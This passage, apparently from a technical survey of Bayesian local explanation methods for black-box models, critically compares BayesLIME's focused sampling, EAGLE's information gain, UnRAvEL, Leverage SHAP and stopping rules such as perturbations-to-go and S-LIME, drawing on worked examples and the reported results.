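The fitted ratio λ/α is 0.03, whereas BayesLIME fixes it at 1. The weaker prior brings the surrogate much closer to the black box's output. But the last interval is narrow partly because it leaves out the uncertainty in λ and α, which are estimated from four numbers. The flat prior gives nearly the same value, with an interval more than twice as wide.

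Banerjee shows that under the flat prior the degrees of freedom, ν, are N − p, where p is the number of coefficients, because the data alone have to determine every coefficient. BayesLIME's prior supplies p fake rows, which keeps ν at N. For a photograph with 20 regions and 25 perturbations, ν is 25 under BayesLIME's prior, giving a multiplier of 2.06, and 5 under the flat prior, giving 2.57.

A Student-t with two or fewer degrees of freedom has no finite variance, although its intervals still exist. In the table's flat-prior row, for example, the interval is 0.87 ± 0.45 but the predictive variance is infinite. Under BayesLIME's prior, the variance is infinite or undefined only with one or two perturbations, where N/(N − 2) is negative or divides by zero. Under a flat prior, a user with 20 regions needs at least 23 perturbations to get a finite predictive variance.

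Such small samples are rare in practice. Slack and colleagues tested their credible intervals at 100 perturbations, where a Student-t interval is 1.2 per cent wider than a Gaussian one. Their formula for planning the number of queries replaces the Student-t with a Gaussian, and they tried it with 200 initial perturbations. The difference in width is 0.6 per cent at 200 perturbations and 0.2 per cent at 500. By comparison, with 20 regions, 100 perturbations and equal weights, a typical leverage term of up to 0.2 widens the interval by up to 10 per cent.

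There is still little reason to prefer the plugged-in Gaussian. Tracey and Wolpert (2018), in *Upgrading from Gaussian Processes to Student's-T Processes*, note that the Student-t requires only one extra dot product for the more general models they study. In BayesLIME the user has already computed s², so switching to the Student-t changes only the multiplier.

### What the Student-t does not add

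BayesLIME's fit does not resist outliers, though the heavy tails of its Student-t predictive distribution can suggest that it does. Those tails come from uncertainty about σ², which all perturbations share, and for any given σ² the errors are Gaussian. The importances φ̂ = VZᵀWY are therefore the same under either predictive distribution, and each black-box answer shifts them in proportion to its size. In the four-point example, if the black box had returned 0 instead of 0.9 at the perturbation 11, both importances would have dropped by 0.225, to 0.15 and 0.05.

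The outlier-resistant regression model in the textbook chapter *Resistant* instead gives each observation its own Student-t distribution around the regression line, with degrees of freedom that the user estimates from the data. An answer far from the line then has less influence on the coefficients, but the posterior no longer has a closed form. Reducing that influence is also probably undesirable when explaining a deterministic black box. An answer far from the surrogate is not a faulty measurement, and it may reveal an interaction between two regions that a resistant fit would partly ignore.

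Work on Student-t processes attributes a second advantage to the distribution. A Gaussian process is a Bayesian model of an unknown function, in which the function's values at any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A Student-t process replaces the Gaussian with a Student-t. Shah, Wilson and Ghahramani (2014), in *Student-t Processes as Alternatives to Gaussian Processes*, point out that a Gaussian process with fixed settings has a predictive variance that depends only on where the user made the observations. In a Student-t process, the observed values matter as well. They multiply the variance by

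(ν + β − 2) / (ν + n − 2),

where ν belongs to the prior, n is the number of observations, and β measures how much the observed values vary relative to what the prior implies. On average β equals n and the factor is 1. More variation than expected raises the predictive variance, and less lowers it. As n grows, the predictions approach those of a Gaussian process.

BayesLIME's surrogate has the same structure, restricted to linear functions. Shah and colleagues prove that a single unknown scale, such as σ², is enough to produce the Student-t process. The black box's outputs therefore affect the predictive variance only through s², which is the same for every candidate perturbation. If all four outputs in the example were half as large, s² would fall to a quarter of its value, and so would the predictive variance at each of the four perturbations. Ranking the perturbations by variance would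 give the same order, but focused sampling would draw them with different probabilities, because those depend on the size of the differences between the variances.

*Hypervolume-based Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization with Student-t Processes* (2016) suggests that dependence on the observed values lets the model anticipate changes in covariance structure. A common factor, however, can only change the variance for all inputs at once. If the black box is close to linear when the background is hidden and very non-linear when the dog's face is hidden, the misfit around the face raises s² and widens the intervals everywhere, including where the surrogate fits well.

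Shah and colleagues found that a Student-t process improved Bayesian optimisation, which tries to find the minimum of a function in few evaluations. On a one-dimensional test function, the Student-t process came within 0.1 per cent of the minimum after about 8 evaluations, against about 11 for the Gaussian process. But Bayesian optimisation ranks candidates by both predicted value and uncertainty, so multiplying every uncertainty by the same factor can change which candidate ranks first. A ranking by predictive variance alone depends only on the leverage term zᵀVz, so it would be the same under a Gaussian with any fixed σ².

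## Choosing which perturbations to query

The predictive variance can help identify the perturbations that will improve the surrogate most, so that fewer queries are needed. Slack and colleagues use the variance in a sampling rule called focused sampling. Chugh and colleagues argue that variance is the wrong quantity for ranking perturbations. Their method, EAGLE, uses information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the feature importances from one more query.

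### Focused sampling

Focused sampling alternates between fitting and querying:

1. The user queries the black box on a small number S of random seed perturbations and fits the surrogate to the answers.
2. The user draws a pool of A random candidates without querying them.
3. The surrogate gives a predictive variance for each candidate.
4. A softmax turns the variances into probabilities, so that each candidate's chance is proportional to exp(variance/τ), where τ is a setting called the temperature.
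5. The user draws B candidates with these probabilities and queries the black box on them.
6. The user refits the surrogate to all the answers so far and returns to step 2, until the explanation is certain enough or the budget runs out.

The temperature τ determines how strongly the draw favours high variances. In the four-point example, the predictive variances ranged from 0.153 for perturbation 00 to 0.229 for perturbation 11. With τ = 1, all four perturbations are nearly equally likely to be drawn, with chances between 24 and 26 per cent. With τ = 0.01, perturbation 11 has a 77 per cent chance and 00 has almost none.

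If the temperature τ is fixed, focused sampling approaches random sampling as the number of queries grows. After 400 queries in the same example, the variance at 11 exceeds the variance at 00 by only 0.00003, so even with τ = 0.01, 11 is only 0.3 per cent more likely to be drawn than 00. To keep favouring some candidates over others, the user would have to lower τ in step with the variances. The 1 in the variance formula does not affect the draw, because it adds the same amount to every candidate's variance and cancels in the softmax.

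### The results from 2021

Slack and colleagues tested focused sampling on 100 ImageNet photographs of French bulldogs, using the image network VGG16 as the black box and batches of 50 queries. For each photograph, they computed a reference explanation from 10,000 random perturbations and measured the L1 distance to it (the sum of the absolute differences between the importances). Focused sampling reached a distance of 0.1 after 300 queries, while random sampling needed more than 450. At around 1,000 queries the distance was about 0.06, or 0.003 per region.

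This test checked for bias. Focused sampling can bias the fit because it changes the mix of perturbations, and the best linear surrogate for a non-linear black box depends on that mix. In the earlier dog example, all four combinations of visible and hidden eyes were equally common, and the best fit gave each eye an importance of 0.4. If a sampling rule draws the copy with both eyes visible three times as often as each of the others, the best fit gives each eye 0.32, and further queries with the same rule will not correct this. The distance of 0.06 suggests that any such bias was small for the bulldogs.

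The paper's main efficiency result uses the density of the error term at zero, P(ε = 0). The density stabilised within a couple of hundred queries with focused sampling, but took over 1,000 with random sampling. This result is weaker evidence than the L1 distance because the density depends on the residual scale s², an average over the queried perturbations, and the two sampling rules query different perturbations. A stable density also does not establish that the explanation is close to the reference.

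Slack and colleagues also reported that BayesLIME and BayesSHAP were on average 53 per cent more stable than LIME and KernelSHAP, meaning that their explanations changed less between neighbouring inputs. For each of 40 test points, they looked for the neighbour with the largest change in explanation per unit of change in input. They tested the methods on COMPAS, the German Credit dataset of loan applicants, MNIST images of handwritten digits, and the bulldogs. The improvement was statistically significant in every case except BayesSHAP on German Credit.

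The Bayesian fit by itself leaves LIME's coefficients unchanged, so this gain must come from focused sampling or from some difference between the implementations. A run of BayesLIME with random sampling would have shown which, but the comparison did not include one. The batch size in this experiment was half the total number of perturbations, so focused sampling had at most about two rounds in which to choose perturbations.

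### Information gain and the missing proximity weight

Chugh and colleagues criticize the published predictive variance for leaving out the candidate's own proximity weight, π(z). Two candidates with the same leverage term therefore get the same score, even if one is a lightly altered copy of the photograph and the other is almost entirely grey. They conclude that focused sampling does not account for locality when choosing new perturbations.

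They derive a replacement from the entropy of the posterior, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For a given σ², the importances have a Gaussian posterior with covariance matrix σ²V, and its entropy is ½ log det V plus a constant. A query at z adds π(z)zzᵀ to the inverse of V. By a standard identity, the matrix determinant lemma,

det(V⁻¹ + π(z)zzᵀ) = det(V⁻¹) · (1 + π(z)zᵀVz)

The query therefore divides det V by the bracket on the right, and the entropy falls by

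information gain = ½ log(1 + π(z)zᵀVz)

The logarithm is an increasing function, so the candidate with the largest π(z)zᵀVz has the largest gain. This product is the variance of the surrogate's value at z, σ²zᵀVz, divided by the variance of the black box's output around that value, σ²/π(z). A query is therefore informative when the surrogate's value is uncertain compared with the noise in the output.

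The derivation holds σ² fixed, but averaging over σ² would not change the ranking of the candidates. The posterior of the importances would then be a Student-t, whose entropy also depends on the residual scale. The next query result changes that scale by an amount that depends on the surrogate's prediction error. Under the model, the squared prediction error divided by its expected value has the same distribution for every candidate, so the expected change in the residual scale is also the same.

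If all candidates have the same proximity weight, predictive variance and information gain rank them identically, because both increase with zᵀVz. They can disagree when the weights differ. Suppose one candidate is near the input, with a weight of 0.9 and a leverage term of 0.10, and another is far away, with a weight of 0.1 and a leverage term of 0.20:

| | Near candidate | Far candidate |
|---|---|---|
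| Proximity weight π(z) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Leverage term zᵀVz | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Predictive variance as published, in units of s² | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| Predictive variance with 1/π(z) restored, in units of s² | 1.21 | 10.2 |
| π(z)zᵀVz | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Information gain | 0.043 | 0.010 |

In the table, the published predictive variance is higher for the far candidate, but the information gain is more than four times higher for the near one. Putting the missing 1/π(z) back into the variance formula would greatly strengthen focused sampling's preference for the far candidate rather than correct it, because the far candidate's answer is expected to be noisier. Predictive variance measures how far the next answer may fall from the prediction, whatever the cause. Under the model, most of that distance at a far perturbation is due to noise, and a noisy answer provides little information about the importances.

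The critique is correct within the model that both methods share. Its practical importance depends partly on whether proximity weights describe noise, which a later section discusses.

### How little the scores differ

The leverage term has a simple form for images if each region is visible in half of the copies, independently of the others. Suppose also that all weights are equal and that N is large enough for the prior not to matter. Without an intercept, ZᵀWZ is then close to a matrix with N/2 on the diagonal and N/4 elsewhere. Inverting it gives, for a perturbation with k of the d regions visible,

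zᵀVz = 4(k − k²/(d + 1))/N

With 20 regions and 1,000 perturbations, the leverage term is 0.021 for a copy with ten visible regions and 0.004 for the original photograph. Adding the 1 gives predictive variances of 1.021s² and 1.004s², a difference of 1.7 per cent. If s² is 0.01, the temperature would have to be about 0.00025 to make the copy just twice as likely to be chosen as the original. Favouring high variance is also unhelpful because the leverage term is largest when about half of the regions are visible, and random sampling already produces mostly copies of that kind.

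Adding an intercept removes even this difference, since the leverage term becomes

zᵀVz = (d + 1)/N

for every z. The reason is geometric. With an intercept, the user can recode each switch from 0 and 1 to −1 and +1 without changing the surrogate's predictions. The recoded columns are uncorrelated, so V treats all directions alike, and every vector of d entries that are −1 or +1 has the same length. In a real sample the leverage terms still vary a little because some pairs of regions happen to appear together too often. Focused sampling then does nothing more than even out these accidents.

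Information gain also includes the proximity weight. Chugh and colleagues set the kernel width to 0.75√d, following LIME's default for tabular data. For 20 regions, this gives a weight of 0.70 to a copy with four grey regions and 0.41 to a copy with ten. Without an intercept, the copy with ten grey regions has the larger leverage term, but its product π(z)zᵀVz is about a fifth smaller. The two rules therefore rank even ordinary candidates differently. Both rules can select only copies in the pool, and a pool of 1,000 candidates generated by coin flips will usually contain none with two or fewer grey regions.

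### UnRAvEL's Gaussian process

Saini and Prasad (2021) criticized focused sampling earlier, in *Select Wisely and Explain*; Prasad is also a co-author of EAGLE. They objected more to the surrogate than to the score. A linear model assumes that the black box is linear near the input, which limits how well it can guide the search for informative samples. They also pointed out that focused sampling picks only from a set of randomly drawn perturbations.

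Their method, UnRAvEL, models the black box with a Gaussian process, which can follow curved functions. It starts from the explained input x₀ and chooses one perturbation at a time by maximising

−‖x − x₀ − σ̄ε/log n‖ + σₙ(x)

over a range of one standard deviation on either side of the input in each feature. The last term, σₙ(x), is the Gaussian process's standard deviation at x, which is large where it has little data. The other term penalises distance from the input. It contains a random shift, where ε is a draw from a standard bell curve and σ̄ is the average spread of the features in the training data. The shift lets the search explore at first and shrinks slowly as the number of samples n grows. In this rule locality is part of the choice of perturbation, so UnRAvEL needs no kernel width.

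Saini and Prasad ran each method 50 times on ten inputs from each of five datasets, with 100 samples per explanation. They compared the five most important features across runs using the Jaccard distance, which is 0 when two runs select the same features and 1 when they share none. On the three classification datasets, LIME's average distances were between 0.52 and 0.83, and UnRAvEL's were between 0.15 and 0.30. On the two regression datasets, a version of UnRAvEL with a linear kernel had the lowest average distances, 0.46 and 0.50, compared with LIME's 0.66 and 0.69. This result doesn't fit well with the argument against linear models. The standard version of UnRAvEL was slightly less stable than LIME on one of the regression datasets.

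UnRAvEL did much worse in the 2026 tests by Chugh and colleagues, who report Jaccard similarity (1 minus the Jaccard distance). On Adult Income, a dataset of US census records that both papers used, UnRAvEL's similarity was 0.28, whereas the 2021 figure corresponds to 0.71. The two experiments used different black boxes and numbers of samples, so the gap shows that the early result was fragile, not that it failed to replicate.

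Chugh and colleagues attribute UnRAvEL's weakness to its repeated selection of points very close to the input, x₀. Saini and Prasad had described this as a strength, since the samples eventually coincide with x₀ and the method converges. But this behaviour wastes queries when the goal is to estimate feature importances. Querying the unaltered input again doesn't show what happens when a feature changes, and a deterministic black box will return the same answer as before.

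### EAGLE's results

EAGLE begins with 10 seed perturbations. In each round it scores 1,000 candidates by π(z)zᵀVz and queries the 10 with the highest scores. Chugh and colleagues gave it 500 queries per explanation and tested 50 inputs from each of six datasets. The black boxes were random forests for the four tabular datasets and neural networks for MNIST and ImageNet. The table gives the Jaccard similarity of the top five features across repeated runs. Its last column gives the number of queries EAGLE needed to match the D-efficiency that focused sampling reached after 500. D-efficiency measures how much the queries have shrunk the posterior.

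| Dataset | LIME | BayesLIME | EAGLE | Queries for equal D-efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.802 | 390 |
| German Credit | 0.645 | 0.631 | 0.775 | 340 |
| Adult Income | 0.669 | 0.674 | 0.822 | 310 |
| Magic (telescope data) | 0.647 | 0.617 | 0.785 | 310 |
| MNIST | 0.733 | 0.765 | 0.861 | 380 |
| ImageNet | 0.704 | 0.755 | 0.825 | 390 |

On the four tabular datasets, Chugh and colleagues found BayesLIME with focused sampling about as stable as LIME. They did not see the 53 per cent improvement that Slack and colleagues reported in 2021, but they compared repeated explanations of the same input, whereas Slack and colleagues compared explanations of neighbouring inputs. BayesLIME did somewhat better than LIME on the two image datasets.

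EAGLE was more stable than both on all six datasets. Its margin on COMPAS was small relative to the variation between inputs, and a method that uses a decision tree as its surrogate did better there, with 0.834. GLIME, which draws its perturbations in proportion to the proximity kernel, had the highest score on ImageNet, 0.920.

Unlike focused sampling, EAGLE multiplies the leverage term by the proximity weight and takes the highest-scoring candidates instead of drawing them at random from a softmax. The softmax probabilities can be nearly equal, so the second change might account for much of the improvement. Chugh and colleagues varied the strength of the prior, the size of the pool and the number of image regions, but did not test the two changes separately. Pool sizes between 100 and 2,000 made little difference.

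#### D-efficiency as a yardstick

The savings in queries range from 22 to 38 per cent. They depend on D-efficiency being a fair measure, which Chugh and colleagues define as

D-efficiency = (det V₀ / det Vₜ)^(1/d)

where V₀ belongs to the prior and Vₜ to the posterior after t queries. Each query multiplies det V₀/det Vₜ by 1 + π(z)zᵀVz, which is exactly the quantity EAGLE maximises at each step. An advantage over focused sampling on this measure is therefore close to guaranteed by construction. Chugh and colleagues add a second measure, cumulative information gain, but for a given σ² it equals (d/2) · log(D-efficiency), so it is the same result on another scale. Their supplement also reports A-efficiency, which compares the summed variances of the importances before and after the queries. It too depends only on V.

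V does not depend on the black box's outputs, so D-efficiency would be the same if the black box returned random numbers. Given the candidate pools, a user could compute EAGLE's whole sequence of queries before making the first one.

D-efficiency also depends on the prior. Chugh and colleagues found that it rose steadily with the prior precision λ, which pulls the importances more strongly towards zero. If V₀ were always the prior in use, the ratio of determinants would equal det(I + ZᵀWZ/λ), which falls as λ rises because a tighter prior leaves less uncertainty for queries to remove. The reported rise suggests that V₀ stayed fixed while the prior changed. In that case, a user can raise D-efficiency without any queries by tightening the prior.

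Chugh and colleagues also measured consistency by combining how often the importances change sign between runs with how similar their rankings are. On this measure, EAGLE reached focused sampling's 500-query level after 60 to 240 queries, although not for every input. This measure and the Jaccard similarity are both calculated from the explanations themselves, so they are better evidence than D-efficiency that EAGLE changes the output. But they measure agreement between runs, and a rule that always selects similar perturbations will give consistent explanations even if they are wrong.

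The supplement reports that EAGLE's 90 per cent credible intervals were narrower than those of BayesLIME and BayLIME. A smaller V narrows the intervals unless s² rises to offset it. Chugh and colleagues did not report coverage, the share of intervals that contain the value taken as true, so EAGLE's intervals may be narrower because they rest on better information or merely because they understate the uncertainty.

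#### Running time

Active selection takes time of its own. These are the average times for explaining one COMPAS prediction with 500 queries, as Chugh and colleagues measured them:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| LIME | 0.11 |
| BayLIME | 0.14 |
| EAGLE | 8.2 |
| BayesLIME with focused sampling | 14.6 |
| UnRAvEL | 102 |

EAGLE was faster than focused sampling on all six datasets, most clearly on ImageNet, where it took 7 seconds compared with 35. Both rules need nearly the same arithmetic for each candidate and used the same number of queries, so the difference in speed probably comes more from how they were implemented than from the rules themselves.

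On COMPAS, each additional query took LIME about 0.0002 seconds, so LIME could make roughly 40,000 queries in the time EAGLE takes for 500. With a black box this fast, random sampling is the better choice. Chugh and colleagues report that BayLIME, which samples at random, had about the same D-efficiency as focused sampling after 500 queries. If EAGLE needs 390 queries to match that, it saves 110 queries but adds about 6 seconds of computation, so it saves time only if each query takes more than about 0.05 seconds. Large networks and paid online services can be that slow, and Slack and colleagues found that focused sampling reduced the total running time for VGG16.

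### Theory that assumes a linear black box

Chugh and colleagues also prove two results about EAGLE. One is an upper bound on the information that t queries can supply:

Σ π(z)zᵀVz ≤ 2d · log(1 + t/d)

The sum is over the queries, with V taken just before each one. The bound implies diminishing returns, because each doubling of a large sample adds about the same amount to it. The bound requires every z to have length at most 1, but an on/off vector with k visible regions has length √k. EAGLE's default prior, with precision λ = d, has the same effect as dividing every vector by √d, which satisfies the condition for images.

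The other result concerns accuracy. To bring the estimated importances within a distance ν of the true ones with probability 1 − δ, the user needs a number of queries proportional to

(d + log(1/δ)) / (κν²)

where κ describes how quickly the queries add information about the least-explored direction. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many queries.

Neither proof shows that EAGLE does better than random sampling. The bound on information holds for any sequence of perturbations, because its proof does not use EAGLE's selection rule. The accuracy result assumes a positive κ, which coin-flip sampling also satisfies. The paper does not prove that EAGLE achieves a larger κ than coin-flip sampling, which would favour EAGLE.

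The accuracy result also assumes that the black box's outputs are a linear function of z plus independent random noise. If the black box is deterministic, the errors come from the linear model's misfit, which depends on z, so a sampling rule can shift the importances towards different values, as in the example of the dog's eyes.

This objection predates local explanations. In *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, MacKay (1992) set out three criteria for choosing measurements by how informative they are expected to be. All three rely on the hypothesis space being correct, meaning that one of the candidate models is true, and MacKay warns in the abstract that this "may prove to be their main weakness". A linear surrogate of a neural network rarely satisfies that assumption.

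### Leverage-score sampling

It is possible to use nearly the same score without assuming linearity. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, did this for the regression behind KernelSHAP. In statistics, the leverage score of a row measures how much that row matters for a regression. In the notation used here it is

π(z) · zᵀ(ZᵀWZ)⁻¹z

which is EAGLE's π(z)zᵀVz without the prior. The difference is that Z contains all possible perturbations and not only those the user has queried. With 20 regions that means over a million rows, but Musco and Witter found a shortcut. Once they include KernelSHAP's requirement that the importances add up to the difference between the original prediction and the fully grey one, the score of a perturbation with k visible regions is simply

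1/C(d, k)

with C(d, k) defined as in KernelSHAP's weights. All perturbations with the same k have the same score, and their scores add up to 1. To sample in proportion to the scores, the user picks k at random from 1 to d − 1, with equal chances, and then picks k regions at random. No surrogate, candidate pool or temperature is necessary.

With 20 regions, this produces a very different sample from LIME's coin flips, and also from KernelSHAP's usual practice of drawing perturbations in proportion to their weights:

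| Visible regions | Coin flips | In proportion to KernelSHAP's weights | Leverage scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 19 | 0.004% | 30% | 11% |
| 8 to 12 | 74% | 14% | 26% |

Musco and Witter then divide each perturbation's weight in the fit by its probability of selection. A perturbation that is selected three times as often counts a third as much each time, so on average the sample has the same weighted squared error as the full set. In the example of the dog's eyes, this correction would return the importances from 0.32 to 0.4. Focused sampling and EAGLE do not include the correction. EAGLE could not easily add it, because it always takes the perturbations with the highest scores, so most perturbations have no chance of selection.

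The correction leads to a guarantee for any black box. With a number of queries that grows roughly as d log d + d/ε, the estimated importances have a squared error over all perturbations at most 1 + ε times that of the exact Shapley values, with a probability the user can set. Misfit appears openly in the bound on the importances themselves:

‖φ̂ − φ‖² ≤ ε · γ · ‖φ‖²

Here φ contains the exact Shapley values, and γ is the squared misfit of the best linear surrogate divided by the squared size of the part it fits. If the black box is exactly linear in the switches, γ is zero and the estimate is exact. If γ is 0.5 and ε is 0.1, the squared error is at most 5 per cent of the squared size of the importances. In experiments, the error of every regression-based method grew with γ.

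Musco and Witter compared their method, Leverage SHAP, with KernelSHAP on eight datasets. The black boxes were ensembles of decision trees, for which exact Shapley values are available, so they could measure the error directly instead of relying on a posterior. Leverage SHAP's error was about 50 per cent lower on average than that of the optimised KernelSHAP in the widely used SHAP library. On Adult Income, with ten queries per feature, the average relative squared error was 0.060 for plain KernelSHAP, 0.010 for the optimised version and 0.004 for Leverage SHAP. Musco and Witter note that Chen and colleagues (2025) later proved comparable guarantees for KernelSHAP, so the advantage of Leverage SHAP is now mainly its lower measured error.

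Much of the accuracy comes from an even simpler method, querying perturbations in pairs. Both Leverage SHAP and the optimised KernelSHAP follow each perturbed copy with its opposite, in which the visible regions are grey and the grey ones visible. When Musco and Witter varied the sample size, pairing cut the squared error by a factor of roughly four or more in every setting, while switching from the optimised KernelSHAP to Leverage SHAP cut it by a factor of about two.

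The closed form 1/C(d, k) applies to KernelSHAP's weights, but LIME's kernel allows a similar calculation. With Euclidean distance, LIME's weight is a product of one factor per region. Weighting all the perturbations by it is equivalent to making each region visible independently with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−1/w²)). For 20 regions and a width of 0.75√20, p is 0.52. If the surrogate has an intercept, the leverage score of each perturbation is its probability under this distribution multiplied by a number between 19 and 23. Sampling by leverage score would therefore be almost the same as sampling in proportion to the kernel, which is what GLIME does. At this width, a user of LIME can get most of the benefit of leverage score sampling by making each region visible with probability p and giving all the perturbations equal weight.

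## Deciding when there are enough perturbations

Slack and colleagues also use the Bayesian surrogate to estimate how many perturbations an explanation needs. Their formula, perturbations-to-go, predicts how many more queries are needed to make the credible intervals narrow enough. They also use the density of the error term at zero to judge whether an explanation is good enough to keep. Other researchers have developed stopping rules that do not need a Bayesian model.

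### Perturbations-to-go

The user queries the black box on S seed perturbations, fits the surrogate, and chooses a confidence level α and a width W for the credible intervals. Slack and colleagues estimate the number of further queries as

G = 4s² / (π̄ · [W/Φ⁻¹(α)]²) − S

Here π̄ is the average proximity weight of the seed perturbations, and Φ⁻¹(α) is the multiplier for a Gaussian interval, which is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval.

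The 4 appears because LIME makes each region visible with probability one half, which gives the corresponding feature a variance of 1/4. The variance of a regression coefficient is inversely proportional to the variance of its feature, so with N perturbations each importance has a variance of about 4s²/(π̄N). Setting the standard deviation equal to W/Φ⁻¹(α), solving for N and subtracting the S queries already made gives G. For a surrogate without an intercept, the exact factor is 4d/(d + 1), where d is the number of regions, or 3.8 for 20 regions. The published proof mistakenly has N + 1 instead of d + 1, which makes the estimate slightly too high.

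Suppose 200 seed perturbations give s² = 0.02 and π̄ = 0.2, and the user wants 95 per cent intervals with W = 0.05. The formula gives a total of 615 perturbations, so the user needs about 415 more.

Slack and colleagues call W the width of the interval, but in the formula it is the half-width. After 615 perturbations, an importance of 0.30 would have an interval from 0.25 to 0.35, which is 0.10 wide. For a full width of 0.05, the user has to enter 0.025. Halving the width always quadruples the total number of perturbations, so G rises to about 2,260.

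The theorem also describes s² as a sum of squared errors, but the formula it refers to divides that sum by the number of perturbations. Using the undivided sum would make the total in this example 200 times too large.

### Assumptions and tests of the forecast

The formula assumes that each region is visible independently with probability one half, so it describes random sampling and is only approximate for focused sampling. It also assumes that the perturbations outweigh the prior, which requires π̄N/2 to be much larger than 1. In the example it is about 61. With 20 regions and a kernel width of 1, the average weight is only about 0.0005, so π̄N/2 reaches 1 only at about 4,000 perturbations. Below that number, the formula gives intervals that are much too wide, because the prior keeps the variance of each importance from rising much above s².

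The last assumption is that the residual scale stays the same as the sample grows. Even if the surrogate's assumptions hold, 200 perturbations give only a rough estimate of σ². The 95 per cent credible interval for σ² runs from 0.83 to 1.23 times s², so the total of 615 could be from about 510 to 760. Recomputing G after each batch of queries reduces this error.

Slack and colleagues tested the formula on 100 MNIST images of the digit 4, with 200 seed perturbations and six desired widths. When they ran BayesLIME with the predicted number of perturbations, the observed widths closely matched the desired ones on average. The observed widths were presumably half-widths, like the desired ones, because full widths would have been about twice as large. Results were similar for BayesLIME and BayesSHAP on the ImageNet bulldogs, over a smaller range of widths because the tightest intervals would have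 required too many queries.

The number of perturbations ranged across images from 200 to 5,000 for the widest intervals, and from 200 to 20,000 for narrower ones. Using the same number for every image would waste queries on some and leave the explanations of others very uncertain. This variation is the best argument for using the formula, even if its prediction for a single image is rough. The test compares only predicted and observed widths, so it does not show that the intervals contain the right importances.

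### The density of the error at zero

The error term of the surrogate has a Student-t distribution centred on zero with scale s. Its density at zero is therefore

P(ε = 0) = c / s

where c depends only on the number of perturbations. It is 0.375 for four perturbations and 0.398 for 100, and it approaches 0.399 as the number grows. For a fixed number of perturbations, ranking explanations by this density is the same as ranking them by s, from smallest to largest. The density adds nothing to what the residual scale already gives.

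This value is a density, not a probability, so it depends on the units of the black box's output. With s² = 0.02 and 200 perturbations, the density is 2.8, but it would be 0.028 for the same explanation if the user expressed the outputs as percentages instead of fractions.

The density can also be high when an explanation is poor. Suppose the black box's outputs near the input have a standard deviation of 0.01, and the surrogate explains none of this variation. With all weights equal to 1, the density is about 40. If the outputs instead have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the surrogate explains 90 per cent of their variance, the density is only 4.2. Low proximity weights also raise the density, because they make s² smaller. If the surrogate is off by 0.2 everywhere, the density is 2.0 when every weight is 1 and 8.9 when every weight is 0.05. Choosing a kernel width by this density would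 therefore favour narrow kernels, which give lower weights.

A rule that stops querying when the density levels off can stop too early. In the example with 200 seed perturbations, s is already accurate to within about 10 per cent, so further queries will change the density little, but each importance is still uncertain by ±0.09.

#### The user study

Slack and colleagues also used the density to choose explanations for a user study. They took 15 MNIST images that the network had classified correctly and generated explanations with between 3 and about 3,160 perturbations. For each image they kept the BayesLIME explanation with the highest density and the LIME explanation with the best fidelity, a measure of how closely the surrogate matches the black box. They hid the most important regions according to each explanation and asked 31 students and researchers with a background in computer science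 to guess the digit. More wrong guesses meant that the hidden regions were more informative.

Participants were wrong 30.7 per cent of the time for BayesLIME and 25.7 per cent for LIME, a difference of less than one mistake per 15 images. The one-tailed p-value was 0.028, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper also reports a standard error of 0.003 for both rates, which doesn't fit the p-value, because a difference of five percentage points with standard errors that small would have a p-value very close to zero.

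Since BayesLIME and LIME give the same importances for the same perturbations and weights, the study mainly compares two ways of choosing among explanations. If the user measures fidelity on the same perturbations used to fit the explanation, it tends to look best for small samples, so LIME may have done worse because of the number of perturbations selected. The study also measured which regions people need to recognise a digit, and these may not be the regions the network uses. Participants did not see credible intervals, so the study did not test whether intervals help people judge an explanation.

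### Stopping rules without a Bayesian surrogate

Users often care more about which features are most important than about the exact importances. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, describe a test for this, which they call a frequentist counterpart to the Bayesian approach. It applies to the version of LIME that adds features to the surrogate one at a time, each time choosing the feature most correlated with the remaining error. A different random sample might lead to a different choice. S-LIME compares the two leading candidates, whose average products with the remaining error are ĉ₁ and ĉ₂, and accepts the first only if

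ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > z_α · √(2v/n)

where n is the number of perturbations, v is the variance of one perturbation's contribution to the difference, and z_α is 1.645 for a 5 per cent error rate. The central limit theorem justifies treating the difference as Gaussian when n is large. The 2 is there because the user wants the same result in a second run, which has random error of its own.

If the test fails, S-LIME calculates a new sample size, n′ = n · (z_α/z)², where z is the observed difference divided by √(2v/n). For example, with 1,000 perturbations and z = 0.8, n′ is about 4,230. If two features are equally important, no sample is large enough, so the user also has to set a maximum.

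Zhou and colleagues repeated explanations of a random forest trained on breast cancer data 20 times. The average Jaccard similarity of the top five features was 0.59 for LIME and 0.85 for S-LIME. In a test on a neural network that predicts sepsis, it was 0.26 for LIME and 1.0 for S-LIME for one patient, and 0.18 and 0.78 for another. LIME used 1,000 perturbations in these tests, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for the forest and 100,000 for the network. The results show that the rule identifies when more perturbations are needed, but not that it works better than using a larger fixed number.

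Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, point out that a user who keeps sampling until a standard test is significant will exceed the test's stated error rate, because each repeated test is another chance of a false positive. The same problem would arise if a BayesLIME user kept querying until the leading feature's credible interval no longer overlapped the next feature's.

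One remedy is Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which remains valid however often the user checks the results. It compares how well the data fit the observed ranking with how well they fit a ranking in which the two features are tied or reversed. In experiments by Goldwasser and Hooker, the observed ranking had to fit at least eight times better for an error rate of 10 per cent. With KernelSHAP, the test kept errors well below the permitted rate, but it usually failed to confirm the order of the top five features within 50,000 samples.

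For S-LIME, Goldwasser and Hooker divide the permitted error rate by 2K, where K is the number of features to rank. When they permitted an error rate of 10 per cent, the highest rate they found was 6 per cent, across 30 inputs from each of five datasets. On two of the datasets, however, the procedure could not reliably rank five features within 100,000 perturbations. They also checked Shapley values computed with the SHAP library's default number of samples, which is 2,088 for the 20 features of German Credit. At a 5 per cent error rate, they could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs.

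Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, instead stop when every importance has a standard deviation below a fraction t, such as 0.01, of the gap between the largest and smallest importances. To estimate the standard deviations for KernelSHAP, they fit a separate explanation to each small batch of perturbations, measure how much the explanations vary, and scale the result to the full sample. This estimate does not require the surrogate's misfit to behave like Gaussian noise.

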